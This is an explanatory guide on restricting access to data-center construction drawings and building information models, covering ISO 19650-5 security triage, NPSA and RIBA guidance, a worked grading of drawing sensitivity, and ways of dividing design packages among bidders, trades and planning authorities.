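# Need-to-know control of data-center drawings and building models

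## What data-center drawings contain and who receives them

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the electrical supply, cooling and network connections they need to run without interruption. *Building Data Centers* (2025), by the law firm King & Spalding, lists utilities, power distribution, electrical systems, cooling and heat rejection, telecommunications networks and security systems among the fields involved in building one. Each field has its own drawings, specifications and equipment schedules. These documents are detailed enough for people who did not design the facility to build it, so they would also help a thief, a spy or a saboteur. Need-to-know control means trying to give each firm only the information its task requires.

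### The main documents

The site plan shows the boundary, roads, gates and buildings, and the points where power, water and fiber-optic cables enter the land. Civil engineers use it to lay out the site. An intruder would learn from it how to approach the site and how far the fence is from anything of value. Structural plans show the position and strength of columns, floors and walls, and the openings where pipes and ducts pass through. In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises owners of sensitive sites, recommends grilles or mesh over ducting that someone could misuse.

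The one-line diagram is a simplified drawing of how electricity flows from the grid connection to the equipment. It shows the transformers, switchgear, backup generators and the batteries that carry the load until the generators start. Engineers use the diagram to size equipment and to check that no single failure will stop the servers. A saboteur could use it to see which equipment has no spare.

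Cooling schematics show the pumps, pipes and valves that carry heat away and the outdoor units that release it to the air. They usually come with controls drawings for the building management system, the computers that control ventilation, temperature and humidity. NPSA warns that disruption to this system could cause an outage and asks owners whether it connects to client networks, so a controls drawing would interest hackers as well as physical intruders.

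Network drawings trace the cables from the site boundary, through buried ducts and access chambers, to the meet-me room, where outside carriers' networks join the facility's own. Cabling firms cannot work without these drawings. Meet-me rooms link directly to customers' racks (the cabinets that hold servers), and NPSA notes that traffic crossing between networks there may be unencrypted, which makes the room attractive to a spy. The route drawings matter more to a saboteur, because they show anyone who holds them whether a site's communications routes are physically separate. NPSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre ask owners whether they have such separate routes in *Data Centre Security*, a summary for senior leaders.

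Camera and access-control plans mark each camera and its field of view, and each card reader, alarm sensor and guard post. The installer needs them for mounting and wiring, but hardly anyone else on the project does. An intruder could use them to find places that no camera covers. Data-hall layouts show the rows of racks, their power and cooling connections, and sometimes the customer who rents each row. Many people have a legitimate need for these layouts, but a thief could use them to find the most expensive hardware, and a spy could use them to find a particular customer's machines.

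### From concept to handover

At the concept stage, only the owner, an architect, the lead engineers and the electricity company that must supply the load see the drawings. More people see them once the owner applies for permission to build. Planning authorities may publish what they receive, so NPSA advises owners to talk to planning officials early to keep sensitive information off public planning portals and out of consultations. Environmental permits create the same problem for American projects. Backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the applications often include the number of planned buildings, the owner's name and even blueprints, according to *Methodology*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers.

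Bidding gives detailed drawings to firms that will never work on the building. The owner or its lead contractor issues design packages, meaning the drawings, specifications and schedules for one part of the work, to several competing firms, most of which will lose. How much the winner receives depends on the contract. Under a design-build contract, one firm is responsible for both design and construction. Under an engineering, procurement and construction contract, the contractor carries more of the risk and may also supply the specialist computing equipment, while the owner has less influence over the design. King & Spalding describes this second type as increasingly popular with data-center owners, but adds that an experienced technology company building for its own use may prefer to stay more closely involved, partly because of its information-security requirements.

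To save time, some owners buy critical equipment directly from manufacturers and hand it to the builder, so the manufacturers also need connection details early. King & Spalding also advise owners with a proven design to keep it as uniform as possible from one project to the next. The advice is commercially sound, but it means that a leaked drawing of one site also describes the others.

During construction the general contractor coordinates the trades (the specialist electrical, mechanical and cabling subcontractors) and so has the widest view of anyone on site. The trades turn the engineers' drawings into more exact ones for fabrication and installation. Some of this work now happens in distant factories. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance on AI facilities from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes power and cooling modules that arrive ready-made,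 and a growing role for rack integrators, companies that assemble and test whole racks of servers before delivery. Rack integrators, which would not appear on a list of recipients drawn up for an office building, help design the rack layouts and increasingly determine the heavy electrical conductors and cooling pipes that serve the racks.

Commissioning is the testing of the finished systems, first separately and then together. The engineers who run the combined tests simulate failures such as a loss of grid power and watch how generators, batteries, pumps and controls respond. They have a stronger reason than most people on the project to see documents from several disciplines, including the written sequences that describe how the building responds to failures.

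At handover the owner receives record drawings of the building as built, with manuals and equipment lists, and passes them to operating staff and maintenance firms. Prospective customers also ask for information, and NPSA says they should receive security details under a non-disclosure agreement when they tender for space. These records stay useful to an attacker for as long as the building stands. In August 2026 a criminal group claimed to have stolen floor plans, electrical diagrams, access-control records and inventories of physical keys from CyrusOne, a large American operator. When TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider* reported the claim, the group had posted no samples and the company had not commented, so the theft was unconfirmed. Researchers cited in the article said, "You can't patch a building." An owner can replace keys and redraw access zones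 over some months and at some expense, but moving a transformer yard is much harder.

### From drawings to building models

Most of these documents now come from a building information model (BIM), a digital model that stores both geometry and data for each object. A paper plan shows a pump as a symbol, while the model records its shape, position, maker, rating and connections.

Each discipline normally builds its own model, and a coordinator links these into a combined view called a federated model. Its main use is clash detection, an automated check for objects from different disciplines that occupy the same space. For example, an electrical designer might run a cable tray along a corridor, 3.1 to 3.2 meters above the floor, while the mechanical designer places an air duct across the same corridor between 3.0 and 3.5 meters. Neither designer can see the conflict in their own file, so without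 the check, crews would discover it during installation. When the coordinator links the two models, the software flags the overlap, and the electrical designer raises the tray to 3.6 meters.

The check needed only shapes and positions, not details of the circuits in the tray, the equipment they feed or the rooms the duct serves. But the linked models may well contain all those details, and everyone who can open the federated view may be able to read them.

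The designers may also use different programs, but they can exchange models in an open format called Industry Foundation Classes (IFC). ISO's *Industry Foundation Classes (IFC) for data sharing* (2024) defines it as a data schema, a fixed way of describing building elements that software from any vendor can read and write. An IFC file can carry an object's properties along with its shape, so it can reveal more than a printed drawing would. The files, drawings and comments are kept in a common data environment, the shared system in which a project stores, reviews and issues its documents and models. This system keeps trades from building to outdated drawings, but it also puts nearly everything an attacker could want behind one set of logins.

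In *Why do we need ISO 19650-5?*, Murillo Piazzi, a technologist at the British consultancy BIM Academy, calls BIM "one of the best hostile reconnaissance tools ever created". Hostile reconnaissance is the study of a target before an attack. Piazzi argues that information once scattered over hundreds of drawings is now searchable and linked, and that more people have access to it because more of them work on it together. His article promotes a security standard and gives no example of an attacker using a model for reconnaissance, but the risk he describes is plausible. NPSA says attackers tend to plan carefully because they may get only one chance, and that security staff can catch them while they gather information. An attacker who already has the model can do much of that work at a desk, out of sight of security staff.

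### What an AI facility adds

A data center that trains or runs the most advanced AI models has more to lose than a bank's or a hospital's, starting with the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the investment behind a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that an adversary who steals them can easily use them. Their size, on the order of terabytes, makes them harder to remove covertly. Network drawings and data-hall layouts are far more useful to someone trying to steal weights than structural plans are, because they show which machines hold the weights and how data leaves the room.

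Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing power has a capital cost of about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. Construction drawings mostly describe the building, land and utility works, but the servers and networks depend closely on these because power is so concentrated. ASHRAE reports that the load of a single rack has risen from roughly 120 kilowatts to several hundred, and recommends that engineers design power and cooling as one system. This also makes it harder to keep the electrical engineers from seeing the cooling design.

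In the most alarming estimate of what sabotage could do, Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of service for more than six months. They had toured the site with former special forces operators. The recovery time came from the site's head of security, and long waits for replacement parts make it plausible. But the estimate rests on a few people's judgment about one site, and outsiders cannot check it because Harris and Harris withheld the component and the technique. One of the operators also said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. Where such additions work, including them in the design is better than hiding the drawings that show the weakness. Harris and Harris want people with experience of such operations to join the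 project at the design stage, which means showing them the drawings.

Drones struck Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Attackers hardly need a floor plan to hit a building that size. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. The survey measures concern, which rises and falls with news coverage.

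*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the power and cooling controls to a related initiative. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a nonprofit task force, sets out preliminary requirements for facilities that could resist the most capable states. It begins with construction and hardware because owners cannot add these protections at short notice. It compares those states' top operations to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. An opponent with those resources has the money and time to collect drawings from many firms long before the servers arrive.

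### Need-to-know, compartments and aggregation

NPSA advises owners of new data centers to share sensitive design information only with those who need it. Under this need-to-know rule, a person receives only the information their task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A clearance means that somebody has vetted a person and found them trustworthy. Need-to-know is a separate test, and the NIST text on escorting visitors that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce lists the two separately. For example, an apprentice mounting cameras in one corridor needs the camera plan for that corridor, while a senior partner at the architect's firm may have passed every background check and still have no reason to open the plan.

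To apply the rule, an owner divides the design into compartments, each a defined body of design information with its own list of permitted recipients. The camera and access-control plans might form one compartment and the network routes another. NPSA's sentence leaves the owner to decide what counts as sensitive and who needs it. ISO 19650-5, an international standard on information security in building projects, offers a procedure for deciding what is sensitive.

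Compartments are vulnerable to aggregation, the combining of individually harmless items into a sensitive whole, and no list of recipients removes this weakness. A room-numbering plan, a delivery schedule and a list of equipment with long replacement times each reveal little alone, but someone who holds all three can work out which room contains the machine that would take longest to replace.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of AI data centers without leaked information, by combining satellite images, permits and company statements. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers from above, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, six sources gave between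 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. Other estimates are less precise, and they expect a typical figure for computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Restricting drawings cannot hide what a satellite can photograph or a county has already published, but it can still protect details that are indoors or underground, including how the systems connect, where the cables run and which rooms the cameras watch.

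## Deciding which design information is sensitive

An owner has to decide which parts of a design need protection before dividing it into compartments. The main international procedure for this decision is ISO 19650-5 (2020), part of the series *Organization and digitization of information about buildings and civil engineering works*. ISO's earlier information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, applies to a single organization, department or system. A construction project spreads the same files over many independent firms, so ISO wrote 19650-5 to cover them together.

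Its British predecessor was PAS 1192-5, *Specification for security-minded building information modelling*, published in 2015 by BSI, the UK's national standards body. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the government agency now called NPSA, sponsored it. The steering group included the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the Houses of Parliament and Network Rail, but no data-center operator. That may be why the criteria for a sensitive building, which ISO now sets, fit data centers rather poorly.

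### The assessment step by step

ISO assigns the assessment to an organization's top management, not to its designers. Managers first consider the security risks that come from wider availability of information, connections between systems and dependence on technology. Organizations that share a project must coordinate this work. A data center's owner and the company that will run its servers there could easily reach different answers if they worked separately.

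Managers then decide whether their own project is sensitive, in whole or in part. Under ISO's criteria, a building is sensitive if a government has identified it as critical national infrastructure, or if it serves defense, policing, national security or diplomacy. A commercial site is also sensitive if it makes, trades or stores valuable materials, currency, drugs, chemicals or gases. The remaining criteria cover landmarks, nationally significant sites, crowded places and venues for events of security significance.

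The list does not name data centers. One might qualify through a government designation or a military customer, but a private facility that trains commercial AI models could fall outside every item. It would probably still qualify under a broader test, which covers anything that someone could use to seriously compromise the security or resilience of an asset or service, or its ability to function. ISO also lets owners adopt more security than the criteria demand, and requires those who are unsure to consult competent experts. IET's *Cyber Security in the Built Environment* (2021), a code of practice from a British engineering institution, offers a simpler test of whether a compromise of information about a building's design, construction and systems could cause economic, operational, physical or reputational loss, and almost any data-center owner would probably say that it could.

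The owner next considers information that is not public and that it may learn during design about its neighbors, suppliers or customers. ISO's example is a survey that finds underground structures or utility networks on private land. At a data center, this might be the power company's buried cables. The owner must ask the organizations concerned whether the information is sensitive and, if so, how to capture, store, share and destroy it. ISO allows an exception where commercial or local sensitivities rule out asking. An owner who wants to keep a project quiet could rely heavily on this exception, although NPSA's form for the process, *Application of the Security Triage Process*, has a column for explaining any failure to consult a neighbor.

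The owner records the result even when nothing is sensitive, and ISO warns that the record may itself need protection. Reviews follow periodically, and also whenever ownership, use, occupancy, systems or the security context changes significantly or an event reveals an unexpected vulnerability. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the British specification gave a change of contractor as another possible trigger. A data center that first serves retailers and later takes on an AI developer would need a new assessment even if nobody had altered the building.

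### The four triage outcomes

Security triage, as ISO calls it, turns these findings into a decision through three questions. Is the project, or any information about it, sensitive? Will the owner gain access to non-public information about another organization? If so, is that information sensitive? The answers lead to one of four outcomes, labeled ST1 to ST4. In the table, "full process" means the rest of the standard: named responsibilities, a security strategy, a management plan, an incident plan and rules for working with other firms.

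| Outcome | Own project sensitive? | Holds sensitive information about others? | What ISO requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST1 | Yes | Yes | Full process for the owner's information and the other organizations' |
| ST2 | Yes | No | Full process for the owner's information |
| ST3 | No | Yes | Full process for the other organizations' information; protection of the owner's own commercial and personal information |
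| ST4 | No | No | Protection of commercial and personal information only |

An owner who reaches ST4 must still consider whether the full process would bring business benefits. If it would not, a senior manager signs NPSA's form and the owner keeps a copy. The construction lawyer Simon Lewis, in *The latest PAS document goes beyond BIM* (2015), described the baseline as more or less the reasonable security measures a company already has.

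ST3 is stricter than the equivalent outcome in PAS 1192-5, its British predecessor. CPNI's *Cloud-based BIM and smart asset management* (2016) lists what each PAS 1192-5 outcome meant for owners who stored building information in the cloud. Owners of sensitive buildings had to apply the government's 14 cloud security principles and write the security requirements into the contract. Owners whose only concern was a sensitive neighbor had to take "appropriate steps" to protect that neighbor's information, and could often accept the cloud provider's own assurances. ISO now requires the full process in that case.

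The change matters to data centers mainly because they can be the sensitive site next to someone else's project. If a developer builds a warehouse next door and its surveyors map the data center's fiber ducts, the developer should now protect that map as carefully as the data center would. But ISO standards are voluntary, and a warehouse developer may not know about this one.

For the data center itself, the answer to the first triage question will nearly always be yes, so the outcome will be ST1 or ST2. The owner still has to decide which of several thousand drawings to restrict.

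### The roles and documents that follow

Outcomes ST1 to ST3 all lead to the same roles. Top management makes one of its own members accountable for security and names one or more people to manage it. These managers assess threats, write the strategy and plan, put security terms into contracts, brief outside firms and arrange audits. PAS 1192-5 called the person in this job the built asset security manager. ISO assigns the duties without using the title, and lets the manager delegate daily tasks, such as cyber security to the IT manager, while remaining responsible for the results. Lewis expected an architect or engineer to fill the role on small projects and thought large ones might need somebody full-time. The person does no design work as security manager. An architect who holds both jobs is in an awkward position, because every restriction on the drawings also slows the architect's own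 work.

The security strategy is the first of the documents. It contains the triage outcome; an assessment of threats, vulnerabilities and possible harm; the chosen countermeasures; and the risks the owner has decided to tolerate. Top management approves it. Under the ISO standard, only people with a strict need to know may see the parts that identify sensitive features or describe risks. This is sensible because those parts amount to a list of the site's weak points.

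A security management plan then turns the strategy into working rules. ISO's table of contents lists headings for the plan that include giving information to third parties, logistical security, and monitoring and auditing. The plan also contains the security information requirements, which the owner coordinates with its other instructions on what information designers and contractors must produce. A separate plan covers breaches, and each firm's contract contains the rules that apply to that firm.

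The *Security Overlay to the RIBA Plan of Work* (2023), which the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) prepared with NPSA and a police crime-prevention body, assigns a similar set of documents to the stages of a building project. The client's team writes a security risk assessment before or during briefing and uses it to set security requirements for the designers. The design team responds with a security strategy at the concept stage and updates it as the design develops. The client also drafts a security plan for running the building and completes it before handover. RIBA recommends putting the rules on storing and sharing project information into the client's information requirements and the project's execution plans.

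ISO and RIBA use the name "security strategy" for different documents. ISO's is management's confidential account of the risks. RIBA's is the designers' record of the building's security measures, and RIBA counts it as a benefit that contractors learn from it why those measures are there. ISO would give that explanation only to people who need it. A project that follows both schemes should rename one of the documents so that nobody sends a contractor the confidential one by mistake.

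Deciding what is sensitive works best early. ISO notes that information released at the very start of design can already help hostile reconnaissance, and NPSA's *Plain Language Questions* raises sensitivity at the strategy stage, before design begins. NBS's *Implementing a security-minded BIM approach* adds that restrictions are harder to impose once people are sharing the files.

### Why ordinary items can be sensitive

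BSI's introduction to PAS 1192-5 is more helpful for judging individual drawings than any list of building types. It names three things to protect: the location and properties of sensitive systems that people cannot see or look up elsewhere; certain information about sensitive systems that are easy to find; and any combination of data, or any more accurate location data, that could compromise the building's security or operation.

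Anyone walking past can see a camera on the outer fence, and the owner may well want them to, so hiding its position on a drawing achieves almost nothing. The camera's exact field of view, cable route and recorder location are not visible from the road and deserve protection. NPSA's *Security in mind* similarly notes that some aspects of security equipment are harmless, while a building's steel structure, which few people would think of as a security feature, may be sensitive.

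Room names reveal what each room is for. *Secure Data Management for Utility Surveys* (2026), guidance from the Chartered Institution of Civil Engineering Surveyors (CICES), warns that scanning equipment can pick up name plaques on doors and the contents of office whiteboards. It advises surveyors to tell occupiers beforehand so they can cover both. Someone with an equipment model number can look up the maker's manuals, published software flaws and typical delivery times. Thousands of identical machines share that number, but adding a room number identifies one machine in a known place.

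Because of aggregation, an assessor has to grade documents in combination as well as individually. A door schedule that lists each lock and a floor plan that numbers each door both look routine, but together they show which room the owner has locked most securely.

Checking every combination of documents is impossible. Ten documents can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and a data center has far more than ten. A more practical method is for the owner to list the conclusions that no outsider should be able to draw, such as which equipment has no spare or which room holds a particular customer's servers. The owner can then check whether everything a firm will receive over the whole project, taken together, supports one of those conclusions. If it does, removing a single column or label may be enough to prevent it. CICES similarly recommends redacting surveys that capture sensitive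 data during processing, and putting only the redacted version in the common data environment unless that system has suitable security controls.

### A worked grading

Suppose a company is building a data center for an AI developer beside a power company's substation. The company judges its own project to be sensitive because an outage would stop the developer's work. Its surveyors have also mapped the power company's buried cables, and the power company wants that map protected. Together, these two concerns lead to outcome ST1.

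The company decides on three levels. Every firm on the project may see general documents. Restricted documents go only to firms whose task requires them, and controlled documents go only to named individuals at those firms. These levels are invented for the example. A US federal project would have to use official markings for sensitive building information.

| Document | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
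| Site boundary and exterior elevations | General | Planning files and satellite images already show most of this. |
| Finishes for the front offices | General | They describe no critical system, and many small firms need them. |
| Positions of cameras on the outer fence | General | Anyone outside the fence can see the cameras. |
| Structural frame | Restricted | Steel and concrete firms need it, but it shows the strength of walls and floors. |
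| Floor plans with room names | Restricted | The names show which rooms matter most. |
| Equipment schedule with model numbers | Restricted | It shows which machines would be slow to replace, and each supplier needs only its own lines. |
| Cooling schematics | Restricted | Several trades use them daily, but they show where one fault would affect many racks. |
| Survey of the power company's cables | Restricted | The information concerns another organization, which has asked for protection. |
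| One-line diagram of the whole site | Controlled | A single sheet shows which electrical equipment has no spare. |
| Camera coverage and access-control wiring | Controlled | The drawings reveal gaps in coverage, and few people need them. |
| Fiber routes and meet-me room layout | Controlled | They show where data leaves the building and whether the routes are separate. |
| Federated model | Controlled | It combines nearly everything above. |

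Some of these grades are debatable. The cooling schematics and the one-line diagram reveal the same kind of weakness, and an experienced engineer might put both at the top level. The cooling schematics are graded lower only because more people use them every day, so restricting them would disrupt more work. The company also accepts that bidders will know the positions of the fence cameras some months before passers-by can see them installed.

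Editing a document can be better than restricting it. If the floor plans identified rooms only by neutral numbers, and a separate restricted list held the room names, the company could give the plans to painters and flooring firms without much worry. A one-line diagram of a single building reveals less than one of the whole site, so it could be classified one level lower. The federated model is the most difficult case because the people who coordinate the trades need to open it constantly.

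### Over-marking, under-marking and the missing list

ISO defines sensitive information broadly, as anything whose loss, misuse, modification or unauthorized disclosure could harm a person's privacy or safety, compromise trade secrets, cause commercial harm to an organization or endanger a nation's security. Almost any data-center drawing could cause some commercial harm in a competitor's hands, so a cautious assessor could justify marking every drawing as sensitive.

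Marking too many drawings as sensitive would make the marks nearly useless. Suppose a project has 2,000 drawings, of which 100 would help an attacker. If the owner marks only those 100, people have good reason to be careful with a marked drawing. If the owner marks 1,500, then 14 of every 15 marked drawings are harmless, and staff soon learn that they can ignore the mark without consequences. They also lose time requesting access to drawings they plainly need, and may start sending files by private email to avoid the wait. ISO wants measures to be proportionate, partly so that small and medium-sized firms can still take part in projects, and CICES likewise warns against unnecessary processes and costs.

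Under-marking is worse in one respect, because an owner can lower a grade later but cannot recall a leaked drawing. ISO calls recovering all the information after a public leak "virtually impossible". Assessors also have a personal reason to over-mark, since people will blame them for a leak but hardly ever for a delay. Requiring a written reason for every grade, as in the table above, helps a little, because a reviewer can see when the reason is weak or no longer holds.

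The standard sets out who should decide which drawings to withhold, what to consider and how to record the decision, but it does not specify the drawings themselves. NPSA's template for the strategy, *Built Asset Security Strategy*, has only a blank space under the heading for information that the owner classes as sensitive. Its threat tables have one entry filled in, hostile reconnaissance, and the owner must supply the rest.

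There are decent reasons not to prescribe a fixed list. Buildings differ, the list would go out of date, and people might stop thinking about anything that was not on it. But two competent owners could follow the standard faithfully and restrict quite different drawings, and an auditor can more easily confirm that an assessment took place than that it reached the right answer. Data-center systems are similar enough from site to site that an industry body could publish a default grading for owners to adjust.

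Evidence on adoption is mostly formal. BSI lists PAS 1192-5 among seven documents that the UK government required companies to use to qualify for government contracts under its building-model program. The international version replaced it in July 2020, and the standards bodies of 34 European countries had to adopt the text by January 2021. ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and kept it unchanged. Its criteria have also spread into professional guidance, since the list of higher-security sites that CICES published in August 2026 is nearly identical to the standard's. However, ProtectUK, a British police site on protective security, still directs readers to the 2015 specification.

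None of this shows how many projects, or how many data centers, carry out the assessment. In these documents, ISO, BSI and NPSA do not compare leaks from projects that used the process with leaks from projects that did not. Such a comparison would be difficult because owners rarely publicize leaks and may not notice them. The case for the process therefore rests on its logic and on the experience of the people who wrote it.

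An owner can test its grading inexpensively by giving an independent engineer only the general documents and asking what the engineer can infer about the controlled ones. If the engineer can locate the meet-me room from the office finishes and exterior elevations, some of the grades are wrong. ISO includes testing security measures among the security manager's duties.

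## Dividing drawings among designers and trades

After grading its documents, an owner has to use the grades to divide the drawings into sets that firms can build from. This is complicated because firms need information about each other's work. An electrician cannot wire a pump without knowing something about the cooling system, and a ceiling installer has to know where the cable trays hang. Most of the decisions are therefore about how much of other firms' work to show each firm, and when.

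### Four ways to split a package

Splitting drawings by discipline is the easiest method because contracts are already divided that way. The electrical firm receives the electrical drawings and the cabling firm receives the cabling drawings. This prevents a lot of unnecessary access. RIBA notes that hundreds of people may be able to review and download project information during technical design and construction, and most of them don't need most of it. But each discipline's work covers the whole site, so the electrical firm's drawings still show every transformer and generator.

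An owner can also divide drawings by zone, giving a firm everything it needs for one building or room and nothing for the rest. This suits flooring, painting and ceiling work, which stops at the walls. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues separates Red Zones, where a facility may process or store protected information, from Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. These zones apply to the facility, not its drawings, but an owner could divide the drawings along the same boundary. Zoning works less well for power and cooling systems, which cross the boundary, and it achieves little on a campus of identical buildings, where one building's drawings also describe the others.

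Splitting a model by level of detail gives different firms more or less precise versions of the same object. The Welsh Government's *BIM Protocol*, a contract template for education buildings, describes typical levels. At the concept stage, a model contains placeholder volumes and the general routes of systems. Developed design adds the overall size of each component and the boundaries between packages. Technical design adds exact specifications, locations and connection dimensions. These levels describe how a design matures, but an owner can also use them to decide how much detail each firm receives. For example, a ceiling installer can work from a concept-level model that shows pipes as boxes to avoid, even after the engineer has finished the technical version.

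The Welsh template includes a responsibility matrix, a table of who models what, at which stage and in how much detail. According to its notes, the client can set a maximum level of detail as well as a minimum, and on a sensitive project it may be sensible to leave some features out of the model or show them only roughly. The template also requires each firm to write the relevant terms into its subcontracts. Otherwise, the limits would bind the general contractor but not subcontractors such as the cabling crew.

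The remaining method is to split drawings by time, so that a firm receives each drawing shortly before needing it and returns it afterwards. Most packages will combine several methods. For example, on a two-building campus, the mechanical trade might receive fully detailed cooling drawings for the first building a month before starting there, with every other system shown only in outline.

### Interface drawings and neutral room codes

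An interface drawing shows a firm where its work meets someone else's, what the loads are and what space to leave clear. For example, to connect a coolant pump, the electrical trade needs the location of the pump's terminal box, its load (90 kilowatts at 480 volts), the type of control cable and the one meter of clear floor required in front. The trade can do this without knowing which racks the pump serves, where the pipes go or whether a second pump could take over. The mechanical engineer can put everything the electrician needs on a single sheet.

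The US Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02NF*, an older design guide for electronic security systems, notes that security panels normally go in telecommunications rooms, so the security and network designers have to agree on space. For this, the network designer needs to know how much wall area, floor area and power the panels need and how much heat they give off, but doesn't need the list of doors they control.

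Interface drawings have two weaknesses. A firm that receives a sheet for every pump can count the pumps and add up the loads, so it still learns roughly how large the cooling system is. Mistakes are also harder to catch. If a sheet gives the wrong voltage, the electrician has no cooling drawing to check it against, and the error may go unnoticed until the pump arrives. Someone with access to both the electrical and cooling drawings has to check each sheet before it goes out.

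Neutral room codes, such as "B-214" instead of "meet-me room", do a similar job for floor plans. The owner has to set these codes before design begins. FacilitiesNet's *Establish Uniform Naming Conventions to Best Use BIM for FM* warns that design and construction teams will otherwise use whatever names they know best. Descriptive names may then end up on several hundred sheets.

Some people need the real names. SecurityInfoWatch's *The Door Naming Challenge* lists fire crews, police, alarm monitoring centers and the people who manage locks and keys among those who depend on clear names for doors and areas. A firefighter should not have to look up B-214 in a restricted list, so the owner needs an emergency version of the drawings that shows the real names. Codes work best for rooms whose layout doesn't reveal their purpose. Anyone can recognize a data hall from its long rows of racks, even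 if its name is coded.

### What NPSA's questions restrict at each stage

NPSA's *Building Information Model (BIM) Plain Language Questions* (2015) lists what a client should decide at each stage of a project. It refers to the superseded PAS 1192-5, but the order of the decisions is still useful. The middle column of the table summarizes what NPSA wants clients to protect, and the right column gives data-center examples.

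| Stage | What NPSA wants protected | Data-center example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Strategy | Sensitive information in dealings before any contract | Site details discussed with possible builders |
| 1. Brief | Information withheld from planning authorities and other third parties; survey data; equipment data on sensitive systems | The power company's cable map |
| 2. Concept design | The project's protection level, security risks and possible countermeasures (also at stage 1) | The attacks that the site should withstand |
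| 3. Developed design | Names and functions of areas, the building's use and sensitive performance criteria | Which room is the meet-me room, and how long the batteries last |
| 4. Technical design | Makers, models, performance and connections of sensitive equipment; specialist subcontractors' documents; emergency and maintenance procedures for the most sensitive assets | The access-control product and its wiring |
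| 5. Construction | Access to sensitive equipment and areas during installation | Camera mounting |
| 6. Handover | Project information after contracts end | Drawings that the trades still hold |
| 7. Operation and end of life | Equipment and information after a sale, major change or closure | Old layouts when a new customer moves in |

The checklist does not specify who should receive which drawing. It does state that emergency and maintenance procedures should be shared outside the client's organization and its embedded firms only on a strict need-to-know basis. At a data center, these procedures would include the written sequences for a power failure.

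**Planning authorities.** Public officials are often the first outsiders to receive drawings. CPNI's *The planning process* advises applicants to leave out descriptive labels for sensitive areas such as control rooms, along with particular attributes of cameras, access controls and vehicle barriers. If a counter-terrorism security adviser certifies that the protective measures are proportionate, the applicant generally should not need to submit sensitive details. If the authority does need them, and an adviser has certified that they are sensitive, the applicant can ask the authority to keep them separate from the main public register and show them only on specific request. ProtectUK's *ACT for Local Authorities* (2025) says police advisers can help planning authorities apply this procedure.

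The procedure covers sensitive sites such as embassies and critical national infrastructure, but gives officials less help with ordinary floor plans. In *Planning* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, British housing minister Matthew Pennycook said the government had issued no specific guidance to local authorities on redacting internal layouts. The decision therefore falls largely to applicants, and some publish their layouts. Corgan's *Design and Access Statement Part 4* (2024), an architect's public planning document for a proposed English data center, includes a floor plan that shows data halls, plant areas and service risers in different colors. Such a plan helps officials and neighbors understand the proposal. It may depart from CPNI's advice, depending on whether the owner considers those areas sensitive, but after publication the owner can no longer withhold their layout from bidders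 or trades.

Restrictions can also come too late. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Decision 080/2019* (2019) describes a council that refused on security grounds to release planning files while acknowledging that some had already been online.

**Bidders.** RIBA tells clients to review tender documents and redact sensitive information. A limited bid set lets firms estimate the work without seeing the finished design. For a camera package, it might give the number of cameras of each type, the total cable length, typical mounting details and the working hours, but no plan of where the cameras go. Only the winning firm receives that plan. Bidders may raise their prices to cover what the limited set leaves out. NPSA also wants tenders to include evidence of how the bidder will meet the security requirements, so the owner can check a firm's arrangements before releasing the full set.

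The type of contract affects how much there is to withhold. RIBA points out that under design-build, some of the technical design may not exist when the parties sign. Losing bidders then have fewer finished drawings to keep, but the remaining drawings cannot be withheld from the winning builder's team, which will produce them.

Sometimes a firm cannot estimate the work without the actual drawings, for example when a new cable route passes through an occupied building. The owner can then use a viewing room, where the firm's estimator reads the drawings under supervision and leaves without a copy. This works for someone who needs the drawings for an hour or two, but not for an installer who needs them on the job every day. Supervision also does not stop anyone from remembering what they read.

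Besides drawings, a project may hand over a Construction Operations Building information exchange (COBie) file, a spreadsheet-style record of rooms and equipment for the people who will run the building. A single file for the whole site could list the room number of every camera and card reader alongside those of pumps and air handlers. NPSA asks clients to agree at the brief stage on separate files for particular purposes or parts of the building, and to keep sensitive systems apart. The cooling maintenance firm would then receive a file that lists no security devices.

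The security designer can keep camera coverage, alarm wiring and device schedules in a separate set, so that the general drawings show only the openings and supports that other firms have to build. The separation is not complete, because security schedules normally identify devices by the same room and door numbers as the floor plans.

**Specialist subcontractors.** RIBA expects specialists to complete the detailed drawings of cameras and similar systems during technical design. Some of the project's most sensitive documents will therefore be created at small firms, on computers the owner does not run. Controls on what the owner sends out do not cover these documents, and NPSA's checklist has a separate question about how the client will manage them. *SCA new built assets*, British guidance on security reviews of building projects, allows for an extra review when a client hires specialists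 who supply or have access to sensitive assets. That review is a good time to ask where the firm will store its files and who else can open them.

**Late fit-out.** NPSA recommends installing sensitive equipment when the client can limit access to a few specialist contractors. General trades first run empty conduits to numbered points and leave the area. A small crew then mounts and connects the devices, using drawings that the general trades never needed. Where logistics make this impossible, NPSA asks for other proportionate measures.

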